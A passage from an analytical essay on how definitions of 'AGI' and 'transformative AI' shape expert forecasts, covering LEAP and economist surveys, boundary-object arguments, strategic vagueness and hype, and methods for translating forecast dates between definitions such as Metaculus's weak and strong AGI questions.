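The study shows that forecasts still differ widely when people agree on a description. If progress is rapid, the median AI specialist expects the economy to be doubling every 13 years by 2050, while the median economist expects it to be doubling every 20. Defining the scenario also leaves individual economists very unsure. Their typical 80 percent range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress runs from 1 to 7 percent, or from near-stagnation to a rate the United States hasn't sustained in modern times.

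### A percentage that wasn't a probability

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, which uses the same kind of scenario in a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Its first report originally said that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030.

The question actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The answers are forecasts of vote shares and don't reveal probabilities. Someone who was sure that 30 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" and 70 percent "moderate" would answer 30 for "rapid", while thinking it almost impossible that "rapid" would win. After readers pointed this out, the organizers changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to choose the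 rapid scenario.

The correction matters for any comparison with Karger and colleagues, who did ask for probabilities. The 23 percent and their economists' 14 percent are answers to different questions, even though both studies describe similar scenarios. LEAP ran a shortened version of the economic survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent probability, compared with 10 percent in the original study. The two surveys' growth forecasts for 2030 given rapid progress were much closer, at 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The gap in probabilities could be due to who took part or when they answered.

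### Electricity or agriculture?

In its eighth wave (April 20 to May 11, 2026), LEAP repeated a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is for technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10.

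In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. The superforecasters gave almost the same figures.

Unusually, one set of answers here covers two rival definitions of transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare plain "transformative" AI with electricity. If that means level 8 or above, the experts give it a 70 percent chance by 2040. Karnofsky compares transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If that means level 9 or above, the same experts give it 35 percent. Changing the definition therefore halves the probability without any change in the experts' views. Matching the definitions to levels is only approximate, because the scale ranks technologies by example and has no measurable threshold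 between levels.

Because the question was repeated on the same scale, the answers also show how opinion changed. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Most of the change was toward electricity rather than agriculture. The share of these experts whose most likely level was 8 grew from 38 to 53 percent, and level 8 replaced level 7 as the superforecasters' most common choice.

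Since the question didn't change, a change in what people expected of AI is a more likely explanation than a shift in the question's meaning. Some participants may still have come to see electricity differently, or nine months of news may have made a higher number feel more natural. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15 percent rose by more than one level and 11 percent fell by more than one.

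The Forecasting Research Institute continued to use shared scenarios in later waves. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the ninth wave, describes using them to estimate how much rapid progress would increase risk.

### AGI by 2050, if at all

In its eighth wave, LEAP did ask about AGI by name. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. Panelists were asked to forecast more than half of LEAP's panel agreeing that such a system exists.

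The median expert put the chance of this before 2100 at 80 percent and, assuming it happens, gave 2050 as the middle year. It would be easy to quote this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but it is a conditional forecast, made on the assumption that AGI comes this century. The overall chance by 2050 is about

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

To reach even odds overall, the conditional chance has to reach 0.50/0.80, or 62.5 percent. The experts' conditional chance is 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so a straight line between them gives a date in the late 2050s. Leaving out the words "if it happens" therefore moves the forecast about seven years earlier. (This again treats medians as if they came from one person.)

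Even here the definition isn't quite stable. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Outperforming the best person in a field is much harder than outperforming someone at the 90th percentile, and the footnote's description doesn't include cost.

The same wave included a milestone that leaves far less to interpret. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the software tasks a model can complete by how many hours a human expert would need for them. LEAP asked when a model would succeed at 80 percent of tasks that take eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. These groups disagree about the speed of progress, and their forecasts can be checked against the benchmark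 to see which was closest.

They also forecast how long the longest such task would be by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

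## Does the vagueness help people work together?

LEAP's panelists didn't need to agree on what AGI is to forecast the length of a software task. But a word that is useless for measurement may still help bring people together. The cases so far differ considerably in how much people did together under the name of "AGI" or "transformative AI", and in what happened once something depended on the term's meaning.

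| Case | Who shared the term | Joint work | Precise versions | When a decision depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's transformative AI | The funder and growth economists | Choosing priorities, research on growth | Half of 2016 work; 30 percent growth | The funder used its own version |
| Economists' projects, 2025–2026 | Economists with very different forecasts | A conference volume, a public statement | Productivity growth at 3 to 5 times the average; full automation | No decision has |
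| Capability scales | Laboratories, psychologists, critics | Grading models | DeepMind's levels; a score out of 100; ARC Prize's games | Each group kept its own scale |
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract | Two companies | Building and selling models | The charter's wording; $100 billion in profits | They added a panel, then took AGI out of the payment terms |
| US defense act | Congress and Pentagon officials | A study | None in the act | Nothing does; the deadlines are calendar dates |
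| Claims of arrival in 2026 | Executives, academics, critics | Almost none | Almost all cognitive tasks; learning as efficiently as people | No decision did |
| Forecasting surveys | Several professions and the public | A shared set of forecasts | One written description per question | Panels will judge the outcome |

### Which of these are boundary objects?

By Star's standard, people must interpret a boundary object differently, shape it through shared work, and move back and forth between its loose version and its precise ones. Almost every row meets the first condition, so that condition does little to distinguish the rows.

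Open Philanthropy's "transformative AI" comes closest to meeting all three. Karnofsky compared it loosely with the industrial revolution, Davidson turned that comparison into a growth rate, and Davidson's conclusions then bore on the funder's priorities. The museum's biologists and collectors worked back and forth in much the same way. But Davidson was writing for Open Philanthropy, so most of this exchange took place inside one organization.

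Microsoft and OpenAI worked together extensively under their contract despite having different ideas of AGI. They could exchange models, computing power and money without interpreting the term, because it was in a clause about an event that hadn't happened. The 2026 claims that AGI had arrived involved even less cooperation, since people mostly used the word to argue. The Pentagon's committee might still turn "AGI" into a boundary object if its members have to combine several versions of the concept to write their report.

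The concept of a boundary object fits better in a regulatory sandbox, where a company tries out an AI system under a regulator's supervision, because engineers and lawyers there can at least look at the same system. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) treats the system and the law that applies to it as the boundary objects, and proposes a further tool to help the participants negotiate what these objects mean.

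The philosopher of science Charles Pence (2024), in *Putting Ambiguity to Work*, doubts that the idea of a boundary object extends easily to concepts, because it usually applies to things or pieces of knowledge that every party already has. Star and Griesemer did include species among their examples, so the extension may still be possible. But a species has specimens, and people still disagree about whether even one specimen of AGI exists, which may be the main obstacle to treating AGI as a boundary object.

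### The case for a loose word

Pence still thinks vague concepts can be useful, and his example is biodiversity. Biologists define it by the number of species in an area, the variety of their forms, the diversity of their genes or the structure of their communities, and these measures can give very different results. Yet Pence expects that a mixed group of biologists, executives, lawyers and politicians in Western Europe would sign a statement that biodiversity is worth protecting, though they could hardly all share the same definition. If conservationists had insisted on settling the definition first, they might still be arguing about it, and more forests might have been lost in the meantime.

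Vagueness may have helped people work together on AGI in a similar way. The title of Goertzel's book covered several approaches whose supporters would have chosen different tests. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI before anyone knew what kind of system would turn out to be general. A precise threshold would have kept some people away, since a researcher who thought robots were essential had little reason to join a project that defined AGI by exams. The threshold would probably have been a poor one too, since even ARC Prize, which specializes in designing such tests, misjudged how long its games would separate people from machines.

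Even people who reject the main route to AGI find the term useful. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for many specialized systems working together instead of ever larger general models, but calls AGI "a useful reference point" for how broad the systems' combined abilities should be.

There is also some statistical evidence from a study by McMahan and Evans, cited by Pence, in which ambiguity in the abstracts of academic articles predicted more engagement from other fields. The effect was small, and engaging with each other's articles takes much less cooperation than building something together.

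Pence takes a more useful condition from the philosopher Beckett Sterner. A word with several meanings can help people act together if the context lets each of them choose an interpretation that is good enough for their own part. A nature reserve often meets this condition, because it protects species, genes and communities at once. But suppose there is money to save only one of two forests. One has 300 species, most of them closely related beetles, and the other has 200 species from many distinct lineages. The coalition then has to agree on a definition, or at least on which forest to save.

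The economists' statement of July 2026 was like the reserve, because nearly 2,000 people could support preparing for transformative AI, whatever growth rate each had in mind. The Microsoft–OpenAI contract was more like the two forests, because the same revenue couldn't go to both companies. Jensen Huang's post that "AGI has arrived" gave readers almost no help in choosing an interpretation. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion about AGI to people using different definitions "without marking the difference".

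Vagueness is also more likely to help people work together if they share a goal. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa note in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that philosophers often credit ambiguity with helping researchers combine different methods to pursue a similar goal. But goals for AGI differ, since OpenAI wants to build it and Bernie Sanders wants to ban something very close to it.

People can also cooperate across fields for reasons that have little to do with vague terms. Fagan (2023), in *Immunology and Population Health*, asks how immunologists regularly work with clinicians and population health experts when they have no major consensus on theories, methods or concepts. This is partly because their subject has many facets, so presumably each group can work on its own part.

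### Replacing the word with a scenario

Perhaps a vague term brings people together, and their joint work succeeds once someone replaces it with something specific. Several cases fit this pattern. Karger and colleagues got economists and AI specialists to answer the same questions by describing three possible states of AI in 2030. Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the skeptic Gary Marcus and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, put their names to one list of ten abilities. California based duties on the amount of computation used to train a model, and Microsoft and OpenAI set an end date for their payments.

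In the remark Moore quotes, Star expected administrators and regulators to try to make the loose and precise versions of a boundary object equivalent. But with AGI, these officials have more often left the word out of the key clause.

But specific wording doesn't guarantee agreement. The $100 billion profit test was specific, and the two companies were still at odds over AGI in 2025. Survey respondents also had specific definitions of high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor, but gave very inconsistent dates for them.

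The surveys are also an easy case because participants answer separately and the organizers combine the results. Nobody has to divide money with another participant or is bound by the panel's conclusion. A shared description made their answers easier to compare, but it might not have helped two companies with opposed interests.

A detailed scenario doesn't necessarily bring people closer together either. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes how AI might become superhuman within a few years. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. According to a summary on daily.dev, they say it is hard to find middle ground with the *AI 2027* worldview because the two sides make different causal assumptions about technology and society. A specific scenario can help them find the step they disagree about, but it doesn't resolve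 the disagreement.

### An impressive meaning and a modest one

Several critics think the vagueness helps some people at the expense of others, rather than helping or hindering everyone.

Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) calls it strategic when speakers benefit from it. In one kind, which the paper calls "glosslighting", a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience understands it in the everyday sense, and the speaker can claim to have meant only the technical one if anyone objects. One of its examples is a well-known paper that claims in its title that a way of prompting language models "elicits reasoning" but leaves open in the text whether the models are actually reasoning.

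LaCroix and colleagues think it is enough that people can be expected to misunderstand and that institutions reward the ambiguity with funding, attention or sales, even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

They mention general intelligence only in passing, and AGI doesn't fit their pattern exactly because it has no settled technical meaning to fall back on. When reporters pressed Greg Brockman, he fell back on something even vaguer, a "spiritual concept". Huang's case fits better. "AGI has arrived" suggests that a machine can now do whatever a person can, but if challenged, he could fall back on his narrower description from 2024, which required only passing exams.

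Taken strictly, the charge would cover many technical words borrowed from everyday speech. LaCroix and colleagues narrow it by audience. They think such metaphors were fairly harmless while they circulated among experts, and even fruitful, as when computer scientists' work on "reward" helped neuroscientists understand dopamine, but that they cause trouble when the public hears them. This distinction is sensible, and it makes using these terms at a product launch much more suspect than using them in a seminar. But their own replacements aren't always neutral, since they suggest translating "superintelligence" as "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory", which takes a side in the dispute.

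### Vagueness and money

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes in more detail who benefits from the vagueness. Ordinary hype promises something soon and fades when it fails to appear, while "deep hype" promises to transform civilization at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now. A company that promises AGI can change the application, the date or the meaning of the term and keep its investors interested, whereas one that promises a better insulin and fails has little room to recover.

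The paper lists nine uncertainties that sustain this. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will come and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, geopolitics, human survival and ethics. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the second group of uncertainties brings influence as well as money, because executives who warn of vast dangers can present themselves as the people to manage them. For example, Sam Altman testified to the Senate about the risks of AI while also backing Worldcoin, a company that offers proof of identity for a world where AI is widespread.

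The vagueness of "AGI" could plausibly help attract investment, but the evidence consists of selected statements and documents, which can't show how much of the money was due to vagueness. When OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in 2025, investors could also see how many people were using ChatGPT. Belsunces Gonçalves concedes that the idea of AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of existing AI.

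The paper also says that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but Shane Legg, one of its own examples, doesn't fit that pattern. In 2011 he gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In November 2026 he gave his "Minimal AGI" a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. If he means roughly the same thing by both terms, his date has hardly moved in 15 years.

The claims in 2026 that AGI has arrived are also a problem for the theory, because a company that says it has reached AGI can't keep describing it as just out of reach. But it can set a new goal. At the White House in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming very soon but wasn't the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow.

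Hanna and Bender (2025) open *The Myth of AGI* with Son's remark. They argue that claims of AGI are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract", and that people use the promised future as an excuse not to deal with present problems. Schmidt, for instance, has said that nobody should worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. It is hard to hold anyone to such a promise when it specifies neither the system nor the date.

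This goes too far as a claim about everyone who takes AGI seriously. Hanna and Bender say that many such people want to abandon all other socially beneficial pursuits, but Open Philanthropy made AI one of several priorities. In their July statement, the economists used the term "transformative AI" to urge preparation for the technology's effects on society, which is nearly the opposite of abandoning the social contract. Schmidt's argument would be a poor excuse even if he had defined AGI precisely, because the emissions are happening now.

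### A goal, a milestone or neither

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The first, the "illusion of consensus", is the most direct reply to Pence. People who use the same word may assume that they share a goal, and so never discuss what it should be. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* contains an unintended example. It says that there is little agreement on a definition of AGI but a consensus that nobody has achieved it, although four academics had argued in *Nature* a month earlier that AI had achieved it.

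In a second trap, "generality debt", researchers call a system general and put off deciding what it should be good at. As with shortcuts in code that programmers later have to fix, the decision gets harder the longer they wait. The Microsoft–OpenAI clause became harder to settle in the same way. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn of "conceptual arbitrage". Because developers settle the details of a system, they can pursue their own version of a vague goal while outsiders believe that the system achieves a different one.

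Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues recommend many specific goals instead of one general goal, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people AI affects. They consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough, and grant that DeepMind's levels arguably avoid the illusion of consensus by separating several kinds of disagreement. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Blili-Hamelin said he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI were thoughtful. The group's main reply to the objection is that people want AGI as a goal because it promises one vision for the whole field, and that no definition would remove the hype around the word.

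If the field does need a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. They could answer that this vagueness leads people to debate what benefits them, as they should. They don't object to contested concepts as such, and they cite with approval the view that disagreement about privacy helps the concept adapt to new technology. Their complaint is mostly about vagueness that people mistake for agreement, so it would apply much less to a shared word with the disagreements clearly marked.

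Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025) that no clear moment will mark AGI's arrival. They wrote after some commentators had called OpenAI's model o3 a kind of AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could tell when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the effects were immediate. AGI's effects, they argue, depend on decades of new products, training and reorganization. They conclude that a company's declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event" for businesses or governments.

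They also think that better definitions won't help, because each kind misses something:

- **Impact.** Whether AI outperforms people at most valuable work depends on how society uses it, so nobody can test this in a laboratory.
- **Internal workings.** It is hard to observe whether a system understands the world as people do, and a machine can pass a test of behavior without doing so.
- **Benchmarks.** Developers can improve the score without making the system more useful.

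When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote this, a declaration of AGI would have given Microsoft a lot to act on, but only because of its contract with OpenAI, and the two companies removed most of that effect within a year. In the forecasts of Karger and colleagues, economists expect even rapid AI progress to raise growth only modestly, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy.

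Their argument is weaker as a case against milestones in general. They accept that AI might learn to improve itself without limit, that this could have sudden effects, and that early warning systems are therefore important. They don't think definitions of AGI capture this kind of self-improvement. But an early warning system would need its own threshold, and someone would have to decide when AI had crossed it.

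### Telling honest looseness from exploited looseness

Intentions are hard to observe, and on LaCroix and colleagues' account they aren't needed. A better sign is whether a person's definition follows their interests. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) call company definitions "political instruments" and suggest that a contractual threshold may reward postponement. Under the Microsoft–OpenAI contract, Microsoft benefited if AGI was declared later and OpenAI usually benefited if it was declared sooner. In 2025, each company's view of how close AGI was suited its finances.

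Exploitation would look like this, but sincere belief could produce it too, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work at OpenAI. The April 2026 amendment allows a rough check. Five months after it, Brockman still said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, so the contract can't have been the only reason for OpenAI's optimism, although the company also had a new model to sell.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes an audit that doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. The auditor asks who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check it, and who may revise the definition. The $100 billion test does badly on every question, because two companies wrote it in secret, both had money at stake, and they could change it whenever they agreed. LEAP's definition of AGI does better, since it is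 public and a panel of experts will judge the outcome. The audit shows who had the opportunity to exploit a loose term, but not whether they did so.

To test whether a company's vagueness about AGI is honest, researchers could collect everything it said about AGI over several years, remove the dates and audiences, and have independent readers judge how demanding a threshold each statement implied. If the threshold was higher for investors than for regulators, or fell just before each launch, honest vagueness would be a poor explanation, since a company that is merely unsure should be about equally vague with everyone. Having named a test in advance and accepted an unwelcome result would also count in the company's favor.

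### Would another word help?

Dropping "AGI" would remove some disputes. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) suggests that rival definitions may answer "different questions posed in the same word". It separates human-like intelligence, which works the way human thought does, from human-level intelligence, which achieves as much as human thought does. With those two terms, Joscha Bach could be right that language models don't learn as people do, and the *Nature* authors could also be right that the models perform as well as people. But the paper's own replacement for AGI is "True Intelligence", and anyone whose favorite system fails the test is bound to object to the word "True".

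Other replacements for "AGI" share some of its problems. Dario Amodei prefers "powerful AI" because it is more precise, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that his definition mixes what a system can do with what people allow it to do, such as order materials and direct experiments. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) divides AGI into commercial and state-run kinds and predicts that countries will compete over which developments belong to which kind.

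Narayanan and Kapoor don't use a single threshold. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, describes a sequence that runs from new methods to products, early adoption and finally adaptation, when people and institutions change how they work. People can disagree about how long each stage will take without first agreeing on what to call the end point. However, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay against treating AGI as a milestone refers to "transformative AI" without defining it.

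Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also prefers that term. As Fletcher and Khan describe his test, an AI agent passes for a job if an employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI, and transformative AI arrives when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This resembles Karnofsky's threshold of half the world's wages, except that the date also depends partly on employers' hiring standards. But "transformative AI" was introduced to replace "AGI", and within ten years it had many competing definitions of its own.

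## Can a date under one definition be translated into another?

Ben Mann, Karnofsky and the economists each use a different test for "transformative AI", so a forecast that it will arrive by 2035 is of little use until the forecaster says which test they mean. Even then, a reader who cares about a different definition has to convert the date.

Whether a date can be translated depends on the pair of definitions. Sometimes any AI that meets the first definition must also meet the second, so the second date can't be later than the first. More often, neither definition guarantees the other, but forecasters can estimate how likely the second is to be met once the first has been. For some pairs, the people who use the two definitions don't agree on any link between them.

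| Date given for | Date wanted for | Link | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Karnofsky's test of half of 2016 work | HLMI guarantees it | No later than HLMI |
| DeepMind's Exceptional AGI | DeepMind's Competent AGI | Exceptional guarantees it | No later than Exceptional |
| A score of 100 in *A Definition of AGI* | Productivity growth at 3 to 5 times the average | A conditional forecast | Depends on how fast firms adopt AI and what they gain |
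| Karnofsky's automated scientist | AGI | A conditional forecast | Either could come first |
| Jensen Huang's "AGI" | Anything else | None, because he gave no test | Nothing |
| Searle's "strong AI" | Any test of behavior | None, because nobody agrees how to detect consciousness | Nothing |

### When one definition guarantees another

If every system that meets definition A also meets definition B, then B can't come later than A. For any year *t*,

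P(B by *t*) ≥ P(A by *t*)

HLMI requires machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Such machines could also do the tasks that made up half of the world's paid work in 2016, so anyone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 should give at least a 50 percent chance of meeting Karnofsky's work test by then.

The inequality limits the date but doesn't determine it, so the same person could expect AI to pass Karnofsky's test in 2028 or in 2046. It is more useful for catching mistakes, such as the 69-year gap that surveyed researchers put between HLMI and the full automation of labor.

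AGI and transformative AI can't be ordered in this way, because either might come first. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI and note that some could arrive before or after AGI. One is "Recursive AI", which could run the whole process of AI research without people and produce markedly better systems. Their AGI score, out of 100, includes one point for keeping a rhythm and one for judging music. An AI without either ability could do all AI research and still score 98, and the resulting progress might transform the economy before any AI scored 100.

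AGI could also come first and change little for years, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't directly predict automation.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Where neither definition guarantees the other, converting a date requires an estimate of the delay between them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, divide the process into three stages:

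1. **Capability existence.** The first system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
2. **Operational deployment.** Widely used products or workflows include the ability.
3. **Onset of societal transformation.** AI starts to have measurable effects, on a significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or geopolitics.

Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third, so a forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

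Past technologies offer conflicting hints about the delay. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so that figure shows only how fast deployment can begin.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain "some, but not all" of the disagreement about timelines. They say that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also cite a survey result, which is better evidence. In 2025, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it at most 30 percent. There is little room to argue about what counts as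 solving one of these famous mathematics problems, which include Navier–Stokes.

The RAND researchers prominently disclose that language models drafted most of the report's text, which they directed, checked and revised. They say they had to correct drafts that confused distinct concepts, and at least one such error seems to remain. The report says that "full automation of labor" requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This makes the 69-year gap look like a delay between capability and transformation, when both dates are for the first stage. The three stages are still useful, but assigning a forecast to the right one requires reading the original question.

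### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities, all of them invented.

| When AGI-level capability arrives | Probability | Chance of transformation by 2040 in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.200 |
| 2031–2040 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.030 |
| Later or never | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.234** |

The 0.02 allows for transformation without AGI, perhaps through something like Karnofsky's automated scientist. The total follows from the ordinary rule for combining conditional probabilities:

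P(transformation) = Σ P(case) × P(transformation in that case)

This forecaster can put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 80 percent and the chance of transformation by the same year at 23 percent without contradiction. If a newspaper attributed the first figure to an engineer and the second to an economist, readers would probably think the two people strongly disagreed.

Suppose a second forecaster agrees with everything except the 0.4, which she thinks should be 0.1. Her total is 0.050 + 0.030 + 0.004, or 8.4 percent. She expects AGI when the first forecaster does, so redefining AGI wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about how ten years of AGI would affect the economy.

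Forecasters can also reach the same total while disagreeing. A third forecaster might be certain of AGI by 2030 but give transformation by 2040 only a 23 percent chance. His total would match the first forecaster's, even though they disagree about both AI and the economy.

Converting a date takes more information than converting one probability, because the forecaster needs the chance of every possible delay. Adding the median delay to the median date can give an answer that is wrong by decades. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2030 and otherwise never arrives. If it does arrive, transformation follows after 10 years with 60 percent probability and after 50 years with 40 percent. The median date for AGI is 2030 and the median delay is 10 years, so adding them gives 2040. But the chance of transformation by 2040 is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, and it doesn't pass 50 percent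 until 2080.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, has two of the most quoted AGI forecasts. Both questions replace the general idea with a list of tests. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked about a single system that could do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the kind once used for the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition;
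- score at least 90 percent on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences with common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college entrance exam;
- learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from under 100 hours of play.

The "strong" version, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, answer questions in many academic fields and solve programming problems.

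Because of these criteria, nearly two thousand people are forecasting roughly the same event, so a change in the median probably reflects a change in what they expect of AI.

| Median forecast | Weak question | Strong question |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The weak date moved by six weeks and the strong date by two and a half years. In 2025, converting a weak date into a strong one meant adding almost six years, but within about a year it meant adding just over three. So even with fixed definitions, the number of years to add changes as people learn more about AI.

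The criteria leave out most of what people care about. A company could train a model that passes the four weak tests but can't do anybody's job. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this narrowness makes forecasts on such sites earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions. Passing the strong test also doesn't guarantee passing the weak one, because the strong test doesn't include the video game.

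Both questions also require someone to test the system and announce the result. A model that a laboratory keeps secret doesn't count until somebody describes it publicly. If nobody runs the right Turing test soon, the date could fall well after the capability exists, so forecasters have to predict what testers will do as well as how AI will progress.

The criteria also leave room for human judgment. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of Metaculus' strong question, can be settled by a demonstration, a credible statement from the developer, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses. In a tiny market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders put a 76 percent chance on its creator *not* being comfortable calling the system that settles the strong question AGI. That market depends entirely on one person's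 feelings, and the list of tests was meant to avoid this.

Metaculus also asks some of the questions needed to convert a date from one definition to another. Its forecasters expect the world economy to be growing by 7.4 percent a year five years after AGI, which is enough to double it in a little under ten years but far below Davidson's 30 percent. They also expect the employed share of the US population covered by the employment figures to fall from about 60 percent now to 40 percent by then. If both forecasts are right, AGI would transform work long before it produced explosive growth. But only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the jobs question, so the forecasts show how the definitions might be linked more than they provide reliable estimates.

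Separate forecasts can also fit together badly. The median forecast for the time from weak AGI to superintelligence is 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the strong test. Yet a superintelligent system could presumably pass the strong test, unless it had no robot to build the car. The mismatch may arise partly because adding two medians doesn't generally give the median of the total, and partly because far fewer people answered the question about superintelligence.

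### Where translation fails

The simplest failure is for the forecaster to leave something out, as Huang did with the definition. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do much better in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. They plan for Exceptional AGI, Level 4 on DeepMind's scale. They treat a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, as a separate assumption, so a reader can accept one and reject the other.

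But Shah and colleagues call it only "plausible" that developers will build "powerful AI systems" by 2030, which could mean a probability of 10 percent or 60. They didn't need a number because they were arguing for safety measures that laboratories could introduce at short notice. An economist calculating the chance of transformation by 2040 would have no figure for the first row of the table.

Other forecasts share a name but measure different things. Sarma and colleagues give the example of "slow takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it to mean that decades or centuries pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses it to mean that the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year, which most economists would consider fast. Converting one definition into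 the other would require a theory of how much economic output each improvement in AI produces.

Some milestones have no test that could show whether a forecast was right. A research agenda by Gruetzemacher and others, also titled *Forecasting AI Progress*, contrasts chess, where players have numerical ratings, with HLMI, which had no comparable measure. In 1995, the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997.

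Checkable forecasts also let readers correct for a forecaster's bias. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, so a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate. Forecasts of "AGI" can't be corrected this way until people agree on when it arrived.

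Disagreement about the delay itself is the hardest problem to fix when translating dates. People who expect fast adoption accept that regulation, legal liability and a shortage of robots would slow an ordinary technology, but they think a sufficiently capable AI could help solve these problems, as electricity could not. On that view, the delay shrinks as AI improves, and past technologies are a poor guide to its length.

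Sarma and colleagues think current evidence fits both views. For example, METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. One side can see this as a sign that AI is hard to use productively, and the other as a temporary problem that better models will remove. Sarma and colleagues suspect that only far more capable systems will settle the question.

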